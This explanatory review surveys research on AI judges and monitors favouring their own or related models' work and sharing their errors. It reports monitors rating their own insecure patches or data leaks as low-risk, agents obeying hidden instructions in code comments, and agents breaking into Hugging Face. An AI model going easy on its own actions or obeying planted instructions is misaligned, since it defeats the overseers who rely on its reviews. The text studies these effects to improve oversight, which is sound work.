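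The synonyms don't appear to have lowered the answers' quality. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 annotators to compare 500 original answers with their altered versions, and the votes showed no difference. The changes also had much less effect on judges that hadn't written either answer. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that the synonyms hid the answers' authorship from the judge.

But familiarity could produce the same result. They explain that some detectors of machine-written text make small edits and measure the change in perplexity, which tends to be larger for the model that wrote the text. Replacing a couple of words with synonyms would therefore make an answer less familiar, especially to the model that wrote it. The experiment shows that word choice matters, but not whether the judge responds to familiarity or recognises its own work.

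Changing the style of computer code had a similar effect. Mahbub and Feng tested two Llama models as judges and had another model rewrite incorrect programs in a different style without changing their output. The judges' accuracy rose in 8 of the 12 pairings (each judge with six rival models) and didn't change in the other 4. Llama 3.3 70B improved most against GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 23% to 55%.

Substituting a few synonyms reduces harmful self-preference, but Mahbub and Feng found that removing the difference in style altogether increased it. They had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They suggest that once style no longer separates the answers, a judge picks the one it agrees with.

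The cyclist problem shows why this might happen. Suppose a judge that would average the two speeds compares Solution C, which gives 25 km/h, with a rival solution that gives 24. Rewriting the rival solution in the judge's favourite phrases makes the two easier to compare, but the judge still accepts the wrong answer, 25. The remaining preference is for a conclusion, and perhaps for the evidence the judge would have picked out to support it, rather than for a style in the ordinary sense.

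This also complicates the familiarity account. If only surface wording mattered, giving the rival's answer a familiar style should have made the judge favor it more. But low perplexity can reflect agreement about the answer as well as similar phrasing. Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each answer given the question, so a model that assigns a high probability to 25 as the answer will assign a low one to "24" however the sentence is phrased. The account can accommodate the reversal if "familiar" includes familiar conclusions, but then it no longer distinguishes a judge's preference for its own style from its failure to notice its own errors.

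Mahbub and Feng tried to separate the effect of familiar wording from that of the judge's own belief by having models write reasons for each other's options. A judge could then see its own argument for the option it had rejected beside a rival's argument for the option it had chosen. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when they had written the reason for it. Their wording, or at least their way of arguing, sometimes outweighed their original belief. The two weaker judges instead became more attached to their wrong option after reading the rival's argument for it. A well-written argument may have made the wrong option more convincing, so for these judges the test may have measured persuasiveness more than resemblance.

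The reversal also doesn't contradict the results of *Beyond the Surface*, where a third model rewrote both answers in a style that belonged to neither of the models being compared. Most of the requests in that study had no single right answer, whereas Mahbub and Feng's judges had already chosen one of four options. Style can probably influence a verdict more when the judge has no firm view of the answer.

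Replacing words with synonyms can also weaken a judge's support for its own correct answers. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by up to 5 percentage points, and fell for the other three. The largest fall was 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger judges.

### Judges that favour their students

Training data is now often generated by models, and a model trained on another's output can acquire its style. *Beyond the Surface* trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen, perhaps because their answers had become more alike.

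Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when a model judges other models trained on data that it or a related model wrote. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each respond to the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of responses, so that each teacher had its own students. The teachers then judged the students' answers to new questions.

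Their preference leakage score compares how two teachers judge the same pair of students. For each student, it calculates the percentage by which the win rate from the student's own teacher exceeds the average of both teachers' win rates. The score is the average of the two students' percentages. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher's student 40%, the average for each student is 50% and the score is 20%. As in the medical study, much of the effect of quality cancels out.

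With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students gave a similar pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% in the same order. Every large score involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama barely disagreed about each other's students, which suggests that they had similar preferences. Both could still be biased, because the score can't detect a bias that both teachers share.

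Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the writer of the training data, using the Mistral students from GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

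The second row means a judge's preferences can pass through two rounds of training with little loss. An overseer might therefore favour a model whose developer never used the overseer's output directly. The score also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no clear level below which the effect disappeared.

How the students learned also mattered. The score was 23.6% when Li and colleagues trained the students on text the teachers had written, but 5.2% when they used the teachers' preferences between pairs of answers instead. It was −2.7% when they only showed the students four examples of a teacher's responses before each question. Students seem to pick up a teacher's style by imitating its text at length.

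The judges identified their own students' answers no better than chance, although a small classifier trained for the task was right 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore contained clear traces of the judges, as their teachers, and the judges favoured them without recognising their source. This fits the familiarity account well, since a teacher should assign high probability to text from a student that imitates it.

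Li and colleagues also tried removing those traces by having another model rewrite the students' answers to neutralise one feature at a time. For this test, Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score dropped from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style (such as tone and sentence rhythm), to 9.8% without the formatting and to 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. At least half of the effect remained in every case. Changing synonyms and phrase order, much as Mahbub and Feng did, mattered less here than changing style or formatting.

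These scores don't show which teacher was wrong, so Li and colleagues used existing comparisons with human verdicts, in which one answer came from a model that had learned from GPT-4's family, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 percentage points in favour of the related models. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce the difference, which was then 18.7 points.

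Preference leakage was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on writing and programming, which may reassure overseers of reasoning. A judge that can check the answer has less room to decide by taste.

### A personal taste or a shared one

GPT-4o's and Llama's similar verdicts raise the possibility that models mostly prefer the same kind of text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models prefer text by models to text by people. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote their own versions. The same models then chose which of two products, papers or films to recommend, one described by a person and the other by a model, though both descriptions were of the same item.

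Human research assistants made the same choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Writer | Item | Models chose the model's text | People chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues treat the human figures as a plausible upper limit on how much of the models' preference could be explained by real quality. By that measure, the models were heavily biased towards model-written product descriptions and less biased for other types of item. The human comparison is limited, though, because only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, and unlike the models they could say that they had no preference. Laurito and colleagues call this comparison a preliminary investigation.

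The same five models wrote and chose between the texts, so the data can also show whether each model especially preferred its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and split them into three effects. The writer effect is how attractive a model's text is to all the choosers. The chooser effect is how much a model prefers model-written text in general. The own-model premium is any extra preference when the writer and chooser are the same model.

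Suppose choosers pick model-written text 65% of the time on average. They pick Qwen's text 5 points more often than that, and Qwen as a chooser picks model-written text 4 points more often than the average chooser does. Qwen should then choose its own text 74% of the time. If it chooses its own text 80% of the time, the extra 6 points are an own-model premium.

Żatuchin found that the premium for a model's own text was +1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and +5.4 for films. The pooled estimate was +1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +4.6. To test the pooled estimate, he reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of the 120 arrangements gave a premium at least as large. A model chose its own text more often than any other model did in only 4 of 15 cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only pair from the same company, showed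 no special preference for each other's text either.

The analysis detected no own-model premium, but it couldn't rule out a small one. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the premium was 4.2 points. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but a much lower chance of detecting one below about 3. By comparison, the gap between models and people over GPT-4's product descriptions was 41 to 59 points, depending on the model.

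The film results are the least certain, with an interval that runs up to 12 points. They are also noisy, because GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid choice in more than a fifth of its film trials. Many choices depended on the order of the texts. Order could shift the result for a single pairing by as much as 42 points, but where Żatuchin could check, it affected models' own texts and other models' texts about equally.

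The analysis covers only five models, none newer than 2024, and one prompt for each task. Żatuchin also declares a business interest. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so it matters to his business whether those systems share the same taste. Anyone can recalculate his figures from the public data.

He applied the same method to a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one that a model had written. He found an own-model premium of 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question also contains the answer the model would give on its own, so the premium may reflect the same preference for agreement that Mahbub and Feng found after paraphrasing. The product descriptions left much less room for disagreement.

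Other evidence does suggest that models prefer their own text in particular. The University of Maryland's Smith School (2026) describes research by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang on models used in hiring, which may systematically prefer résumés they generated themselves. The medical judges also favoured their own answers, and because they were choosing among model-written texts, a general preference for such text can't explain their choices. In Laurito and colleagues' experiments, the alternative was always a human text, and GPT-4's product descriptions won between 77% and 95% of the time, whichever model was choosing. Such a strong shared preference for model-written text may have left little room to detect any extra preference a model had for its own.

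## Recognising, or being told, who did the reasoning

Familiar wording can raise a score even if the judge doesn't know who wrote the text. But a judge may also recognise its own work from the text alone, or someone may tell it, truthfully or not, that the work is its own. The text may also appear in the conversation as the judge's own earlier turn. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's, and the model normally wrote the assistant's turns itself. Experiments on these three situations have given quite different results.

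### Whether judges can pick out their own work

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that LLM judges favour their own work because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. In separate tests, the model picked the summary it had written and the one it preferred. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, while the other two models did little better than chance.

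Panickssery and colleagues then used 500 of the articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. On XSum, GPT-3.5's recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its self-preference score from 0.58 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. Across the training runs, self-preference increased almost linearly with recognition. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that recognition causes self-preference.

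Their control runs suggest a simpler explanation, that a model trained to pick one kind of summary may keep picking it whatever the question is. In one run, they trained GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two CNN summaries. Its recognition score on CNN articles then fell from 0.48 to 0.17 and its self-preference score from 0.43 to 0.19, probably because it kept picking the longer summary and its own were usually shorter. In the same way, a model trained to pick out its own summary may pick it again when asked which is better, which would raise both scores even if recognition had no effect on preference.

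Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, adapted the security questions that services use to check a customer's identity. Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, wrote questions whose answers should let them recognise themselves. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to find its own answer among two, three or five. The models seem to have chosen the best answer, so weak models often mistook strong models' answers for their own. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, well below chance. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred.

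*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by showing them one text at a time. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When asked to name the author from a list of all ten, the models were right about 10–11% of the time, against 10% by chance. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of those texts. GPT-5 once attributed a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y". The text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model.

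Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a text. Average accuracy was 82% for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500, below the 90% that a model would get by always answering "no". But a model can score below that baseline even when its answers carry some information about authorship. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 1,000 texts, and says it wrote 60% of its own and 40% of the rest. It is correct on 60 of its own texts and 540 of the other 900, an accuracy of 60%.

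A model's answer when asked whether it wrote a text also depends on how readily it claims authorship. GPT-5 almost never did, and in one case its reasoning was that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models not to recognise themselves.

### Why the recognition tests disagree

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to differences in test design. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models recognised their own text better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and better when the texts appeared in the user's turn than in the assistant's.

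Text quality affected the results in every version of the test. Models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, and did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. In the paired tests, the rate at which models preferred their own text accounted for 61–89% of the variation in how often they recognised it. This makes the link that Panickssery and colleagues found between recognition and preference less surprising, since a model that claims whichever text it thinks is better will score similarly on both.

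Some recognition remained after allowing for differences in quality. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against an equally strong rival, 21 of 23 model set-ups were above chance in the paired test when the texts were placed in the user's turn. However, they didn't control for length or correctness, either of which might reveal who wrote an answer, and they didn't test chains of thought.

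St. Amand and colleagues also trained three small models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers to general requests. In the training set-up with the largest effect, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of its seven training set-ups. When GPT-OSS was trained to identify Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. The researchers take this as a sign that models prefer text they believe they wrote. But the training could also have taught GPT-OSS to pick Qwen's text out of habit, and the shifts were largest where the training most resembled judging.

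Some models therefore seem able to recognise their own output, but only weakly, and self-preference doesn't require recognition. In the preference leakage experiments, teacher models favoured their students' answers without being able to identify them.

A model may also respond differently to its own text even if it can't say that it wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured at each token how uncertain the reader was about what would come next. Every model was less uncertain when reading its own answers. They tested Llama 3.1 70B in several formats, and its gap was largest when the text was in the assistant's turn. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and in a version of Llama from before its chat training. G. and Lindsey didn't ask the models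 to grade anything, so it isn't known whether this extra certainty affects a model's verdict.

### What a label does

A judge that is told who the author is doesn't need to recognise them. But a label that names a model can also mislead the judge, because the name has a reputation. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSum, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail. The labels had no effect on Llama 2's preference on either collection.

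In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rated blog posts by all three models under true and false labels. The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of the post. With true labels, Claude would therefore look biased towards itself and Gemini biased against itself, though both might simply be responding to the names.

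*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* uses labels that don't name any model. After its blind test of story selections, the researchers paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. The judge then rated each selection twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, and whether the label was true made no significant difference.

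All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how far each label moved them from their blind ratings:

| Judge | Change when labelled "own" | Change when labelled "another model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

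Averaged over the ten judges, about two-thirds of the gap came from marking down work attributed to another model. Labels may lower judges' scores for others' work more than they raise scores for their own. Similarly, people sometimes reject their own arguments after being told that someone else made them.

The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The effect on the overall score was smaller, at 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. The "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 points.

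Judges may also respond to unintended labels. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that judges' scores shifted depending on which author the filename suggested. Its judges had a small but lasting preference for human authors over models, and larger preferences that varied with the text. But labels can't explain every case of self-preference, since the medical judges ranked their own answers higher without seeing any names.

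### Reviewing an action the judge has just taken

Coding agents often write a change to a program and then check it themselves. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears in the conversation. The model rated the action in a fresh context, where the user's turn presented it for review. It also rated the same action when the action was in an assistant turn, either in that same reply or in a later turn. The text and the judge stayed the same, so familiar wording and shared errors can't by themselves explain a change in the rating.

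Khullar and colleagues used four datasets and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI:

- In the first, models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems and rated whether they were correct. Software tests supplied the right answer.
- In the second, comments hidden in the code told the model to do something insecure. The researchers kept only the patches in which it had obeyed, and the models rated the risk or decided whether to approve the patch.
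- The third contained 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings.
- In the fourth, an agent handling a company's email could leak confidential documents.

When the model rated patches in a fresh context, a patch that passed the tests had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than one that failed. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. Compared with the fresh context, ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so raising the rating required to accept a patch would not fully correct the problem.

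The effect on security decisions could be larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when reviewing it as their own earlier work. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 after its own turn. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason produced no consistent improvement.

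Ratings changed much less when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the same position. This suggests that the effect depends on whether the model wrote the text, as well as on where the text appears. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to commitment in people, who may defend a course of action because they chose it. The extra certainty that G. and Lindsey measured could partly explain the effect, since it too is greatest for a model's own text in the assistant's turn, but neither study tested the connection.

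### Why stating the author did little for code

Khullar and colleagues also showed the judge an insecure patch in a fresh context and told it that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings across the three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers concluded that explicitly stating authorship doesn't reliably cause the bias.

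This result is close to the label experiment's, although the two seem to contradict each other. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale. The shift for research proposals is about 2% of that scale's range, and half a point in Khullar and colleagues' test is 5%. The code ratings could therefore contain an effect as large as the one for proposals. The label experiment tested whether labels had any effect, while Khullar and colleagues were comparing labels with the much larger shifts that followed a model's own turn.

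The label's effect probably also depends on the task. The originality of a set of story elements is a matter of opinion, so a judge who is unsure of the score has little besides the label to go on. In a patch, a judge can see an insecure command whoever wrote it. The proposals fit this explanation only loosely, since their quality is also a matter of opinion but they showed a small effect.

The label's effect may also depend on what the judge is scoring. Security and correctness are closer to a proposal's feasibility than to its novelty, and the "own" label lowered feasibility scores. If a label makes a judge more enthusiastic about an idea but more doubtful that it will work, it could have little effect on a code review, or even make the review stricter. Nobody has yet tried the anonymous labels on mathematical solutions or other reasoning with a checkable answer, which would be the most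 direct test for overseers of reasoning.

### Monitors tested on fixed examples

Developers often test a monitor by having it rate a fixed set of actions. The monitor didn't take any of these itself, so the test can miss the leniency that appears when it reviews its own actions.

Suppose a developer blocks any action with a risk rating of 5 or more. On the fixed examples, the dangerous actions average 7 and the monitor catches nearly all of them. If its ratings drop by 3 points when it reviews what it has just done, dangerous actions will average 4 and most will get through, a failure the test on fixed examples would not have revealed.

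Khullar and colleagues' data show how this could happen. Ratings of another model's patches were 99% accurate both in the assistant's turn and in a fresh context. The comparison is imperfect because Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches while GPT-5 rated its own, and the two models may differ in skill as judges. Their grid of models rating one another's patches is better evidence, and there the inflated ratings occurred mainly when a model judged its own patches.

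Fixed examples can even suggest the opposite bias. When Khullar and colleagues presented ready-made essays as the judge's own work, seven of ten models rated them more harmful on average. The largest shift was 2.42 points, for Gemma 3 27B. But the models did underrate the risk in the computer-use scenarios, which were also ready-made, so a fixed test doesn't always hide the bias.

Pasting text into the assistant's turn may not work as a substitute because models can sometimes detect it. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food, then started its answer with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model could often report that someone had inserted those words. The researchers then replaced its internal representation of the request with one from a request to describe haggis, and the model stopped reporting the insertion. It had apparently been comparing the text with what it had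 planned to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models check a text against their earlier intentions.

A realistic test would therefore have the monitor take actions itself and rate them in the format it will use in practice. Khullar and colleagues' tests were short and simple, so the size of the effect in a long agent run is unknown. If GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the agents that broke into Hugging Face as outside material, the effect also doesn't explain why Sol was lenient towards those agents.

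Moving the action into a fresh context is an easy way to avoid the problem, and a fresh copy of the model judged these patches almost perfectly. But a fresh copy has the same knowledge and habits, so it can still miss errors it would have made itself.

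## Accepting the errors one would have made oneself

A judge that would itself solve the cyclist problem by averaging the two speeds will accept Solution C, regardless of its wording or author. If such errors are common, we should expect judges to be most lenient towards models that make the same mistakes they do, including models from other companies.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Error overlap is how often two models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracies predict by chance. Error consistency is one way to put a number on it. If two models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 94% of questions, instead of the 82% expected by chance, their error consistency is

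(0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67.

On 100 questions, each of these models makes 10 mistakes. At 94% agreement, 7 of the 10 fall on the same questions, compared with 1 expected by chance.

A judge that goes by its own answer will accept a wrong answer only if it would have given the same one. CAPA, which treats different wrong answers as disagreement, is therefore a better guide to what such a judge would miss. To calculate it, Goel and colleagues work out how likely two models are to choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. Expected agreement is lower than before, because two unrelated models that are both wrong will often choose different wrong options. With n options per question, it is

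expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. The rest of the formula stays the same.

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions, always with full confidence. Each gets 60 right, and they are both right on 50 questions and both wrong on 30. Their error consistency is 0.58, whichever wrong options they choose. But CAPA is 0.66 if they choose the same wrong option on all 30 questions, and 0.32 if they do so on only 10. If one model judged the other's answers by comparing them with its own, it would accept 30 wrong answers in the first case and 10 in the second.

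### Judges that go by their own answers

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard exam-style questions. The judges had no answer key, and they gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, though the Llama model got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model got 41%.

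Part of that correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble strong judges and also deserve higher marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. It was statistically significant for all nine.

A judge with no stylistic preferences could produce this result. Suppose it answers every question itself and accepts only the answers that match its own. Its mark for a model is then the observed agreement between the two. Among equally accurate models, observed agreement rises linearly with CAPA, so this judge would show a stronger link between similarity and marks than any of the nine did. Goel and colleagues call the effect "affinity bias", after the tendency of recruiters to favour candidates like themselves, but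 their data can be explained without such a preference. They also note that they found only a correlation. To show that similarity causes higher marks, they would need a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking other models, so style could not affect the marks. Suppose this judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and another model gets 60, with 55 that both get right and 15 that both get wrong. If they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 15, the model's mark is 55 + 9 = 64. A model closely related to the judge might choose the same wrong option on 13 of the 15 and get 68, although it is no more accurate.

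The real results followed this pattern. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A judge can therefore appear to favour its own company's models even if it looks only at their final answers.

### How much models' mistakes overlap

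Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same errors on two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and would mislead unrelated test-takers too. But an overseer that would choose the same wrong option will miss the error, whatever the reason they agree.

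Models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. A shared architecture added another 8 points on the second leaderboard, the only one for which Kim and colleagues had architecture data. On the first leaderboard, agreement on errors also rose by about 5 points with each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, more than the effect of a shared company.

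Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong, they chose the same option 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models from the second leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and it was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. The data end in early 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

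Higher error consistency doesn't necessarily mean more undetected errors. In the earlier example, the two models with 90% accuracy had an error consistency of 0.67 and were both wrong on 7 of 100 questions. The two with 60% accuracy had a lower error consistency, 0.58, but were both wrong on 30.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the contributions of accuracy and overlap. Fifteen open-weight models from five families judged the same true and false claims, none of which they had written. Gorbett and colleagues call it a false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

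false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, the share falls to 6.8%.

The correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family (0.36) and from different families (0.26). They measured these with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. The actual rate of false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, the correlation was again lower across families, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them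 (8.4%). Two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. Leaving them out lowered the second probe's cross-family rate to 8.4%, the same as its within-family rate, and didn't change the first probe's rates.

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so one can infer little about how many errors two models share from the fact that they come from different families. This also limits what a panel of judges from different companies can achieve.

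Reading the activations instead of the models' yes-or-no answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, after Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes. This reduction came almost entirely from higher accuracy. The errors were about as correlated, at 0.28 for the activations and 0.25 for the yes-or-no answers.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims with their opposites, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. If they both accept only the false one, their agreement looks the same as agreement on a true claim. On three of the datasets, typically 8–37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the contradictions could confirm only 2–11%.

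Since the models hadn't written the claims, a preference for their own work can't explain these shared errors. But Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that two models might still accept a false claim because its wording is familiar to both. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason before giving a verdict.

### Learning from a supervisor with different gaps

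Overlap also matters when one model learns from another's labels. Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model trains on labels from a weaker one. They tested four supervisors with 1–3 billion parameters and three students with 7–9 billion on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had already trained on each task and averaged 79.2% accuracy. The students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing that of their supervisors.

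Students improved most on tasks where their original mistakes were least like their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Much of the correlation therefore came from some supervisors being further ahead of their students in accuracy.

Goel and colleagues also trained copies of the students on the correct labels to find out what the students had learned. The students with weak supervisors were right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and these copies got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. A supervisor with the same gaps as its student would not have this extra knowledge to pass on.

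### When a second opinion helps

A verifier can be accurate overall and still add little if it accepts most of the errors it needs to catch. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measured how much a verifier would improve a solver's results. They imagined a solver that keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution. Verifier gain is the share of accepted solutions that are right, minus the solver's original accuracy. If a is the solver's accuracy, t the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones it accepts, then

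gain = at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a.

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right and the verifier accepts 90% of the right solutions, or 54. If it also accepts 30% of the 40 wrong solutions, or 12, then 82% of the 66 accepted solutions are right, a gain of 0.22 over the solver's accuracy. If it instead accepts 60% of the wrong solutions, or 24, only 69% of the accepted solutions are right, and the gain is 0.09.

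The formula can overstate the benefit when some problems are much harder than others. If the solver always fails a problem, repeated attempts only give the verifier more chances to accept a wrong solution. Lu and colleagues compared the formula with real repeated attempts for 144 pairs of models. The formula predicted which pairs would improve most, and did so better with up to ten attempts than with three.

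The full study covered 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, ranging from competition maths and Sudoku to scientific knowledge. Verifiers reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Lu and colleagues compared models checking themselves, other models in their family, and models from other families. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families.

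Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. If stronger models were more lenient in general, they would also have accepted more wrong solutions from other families.

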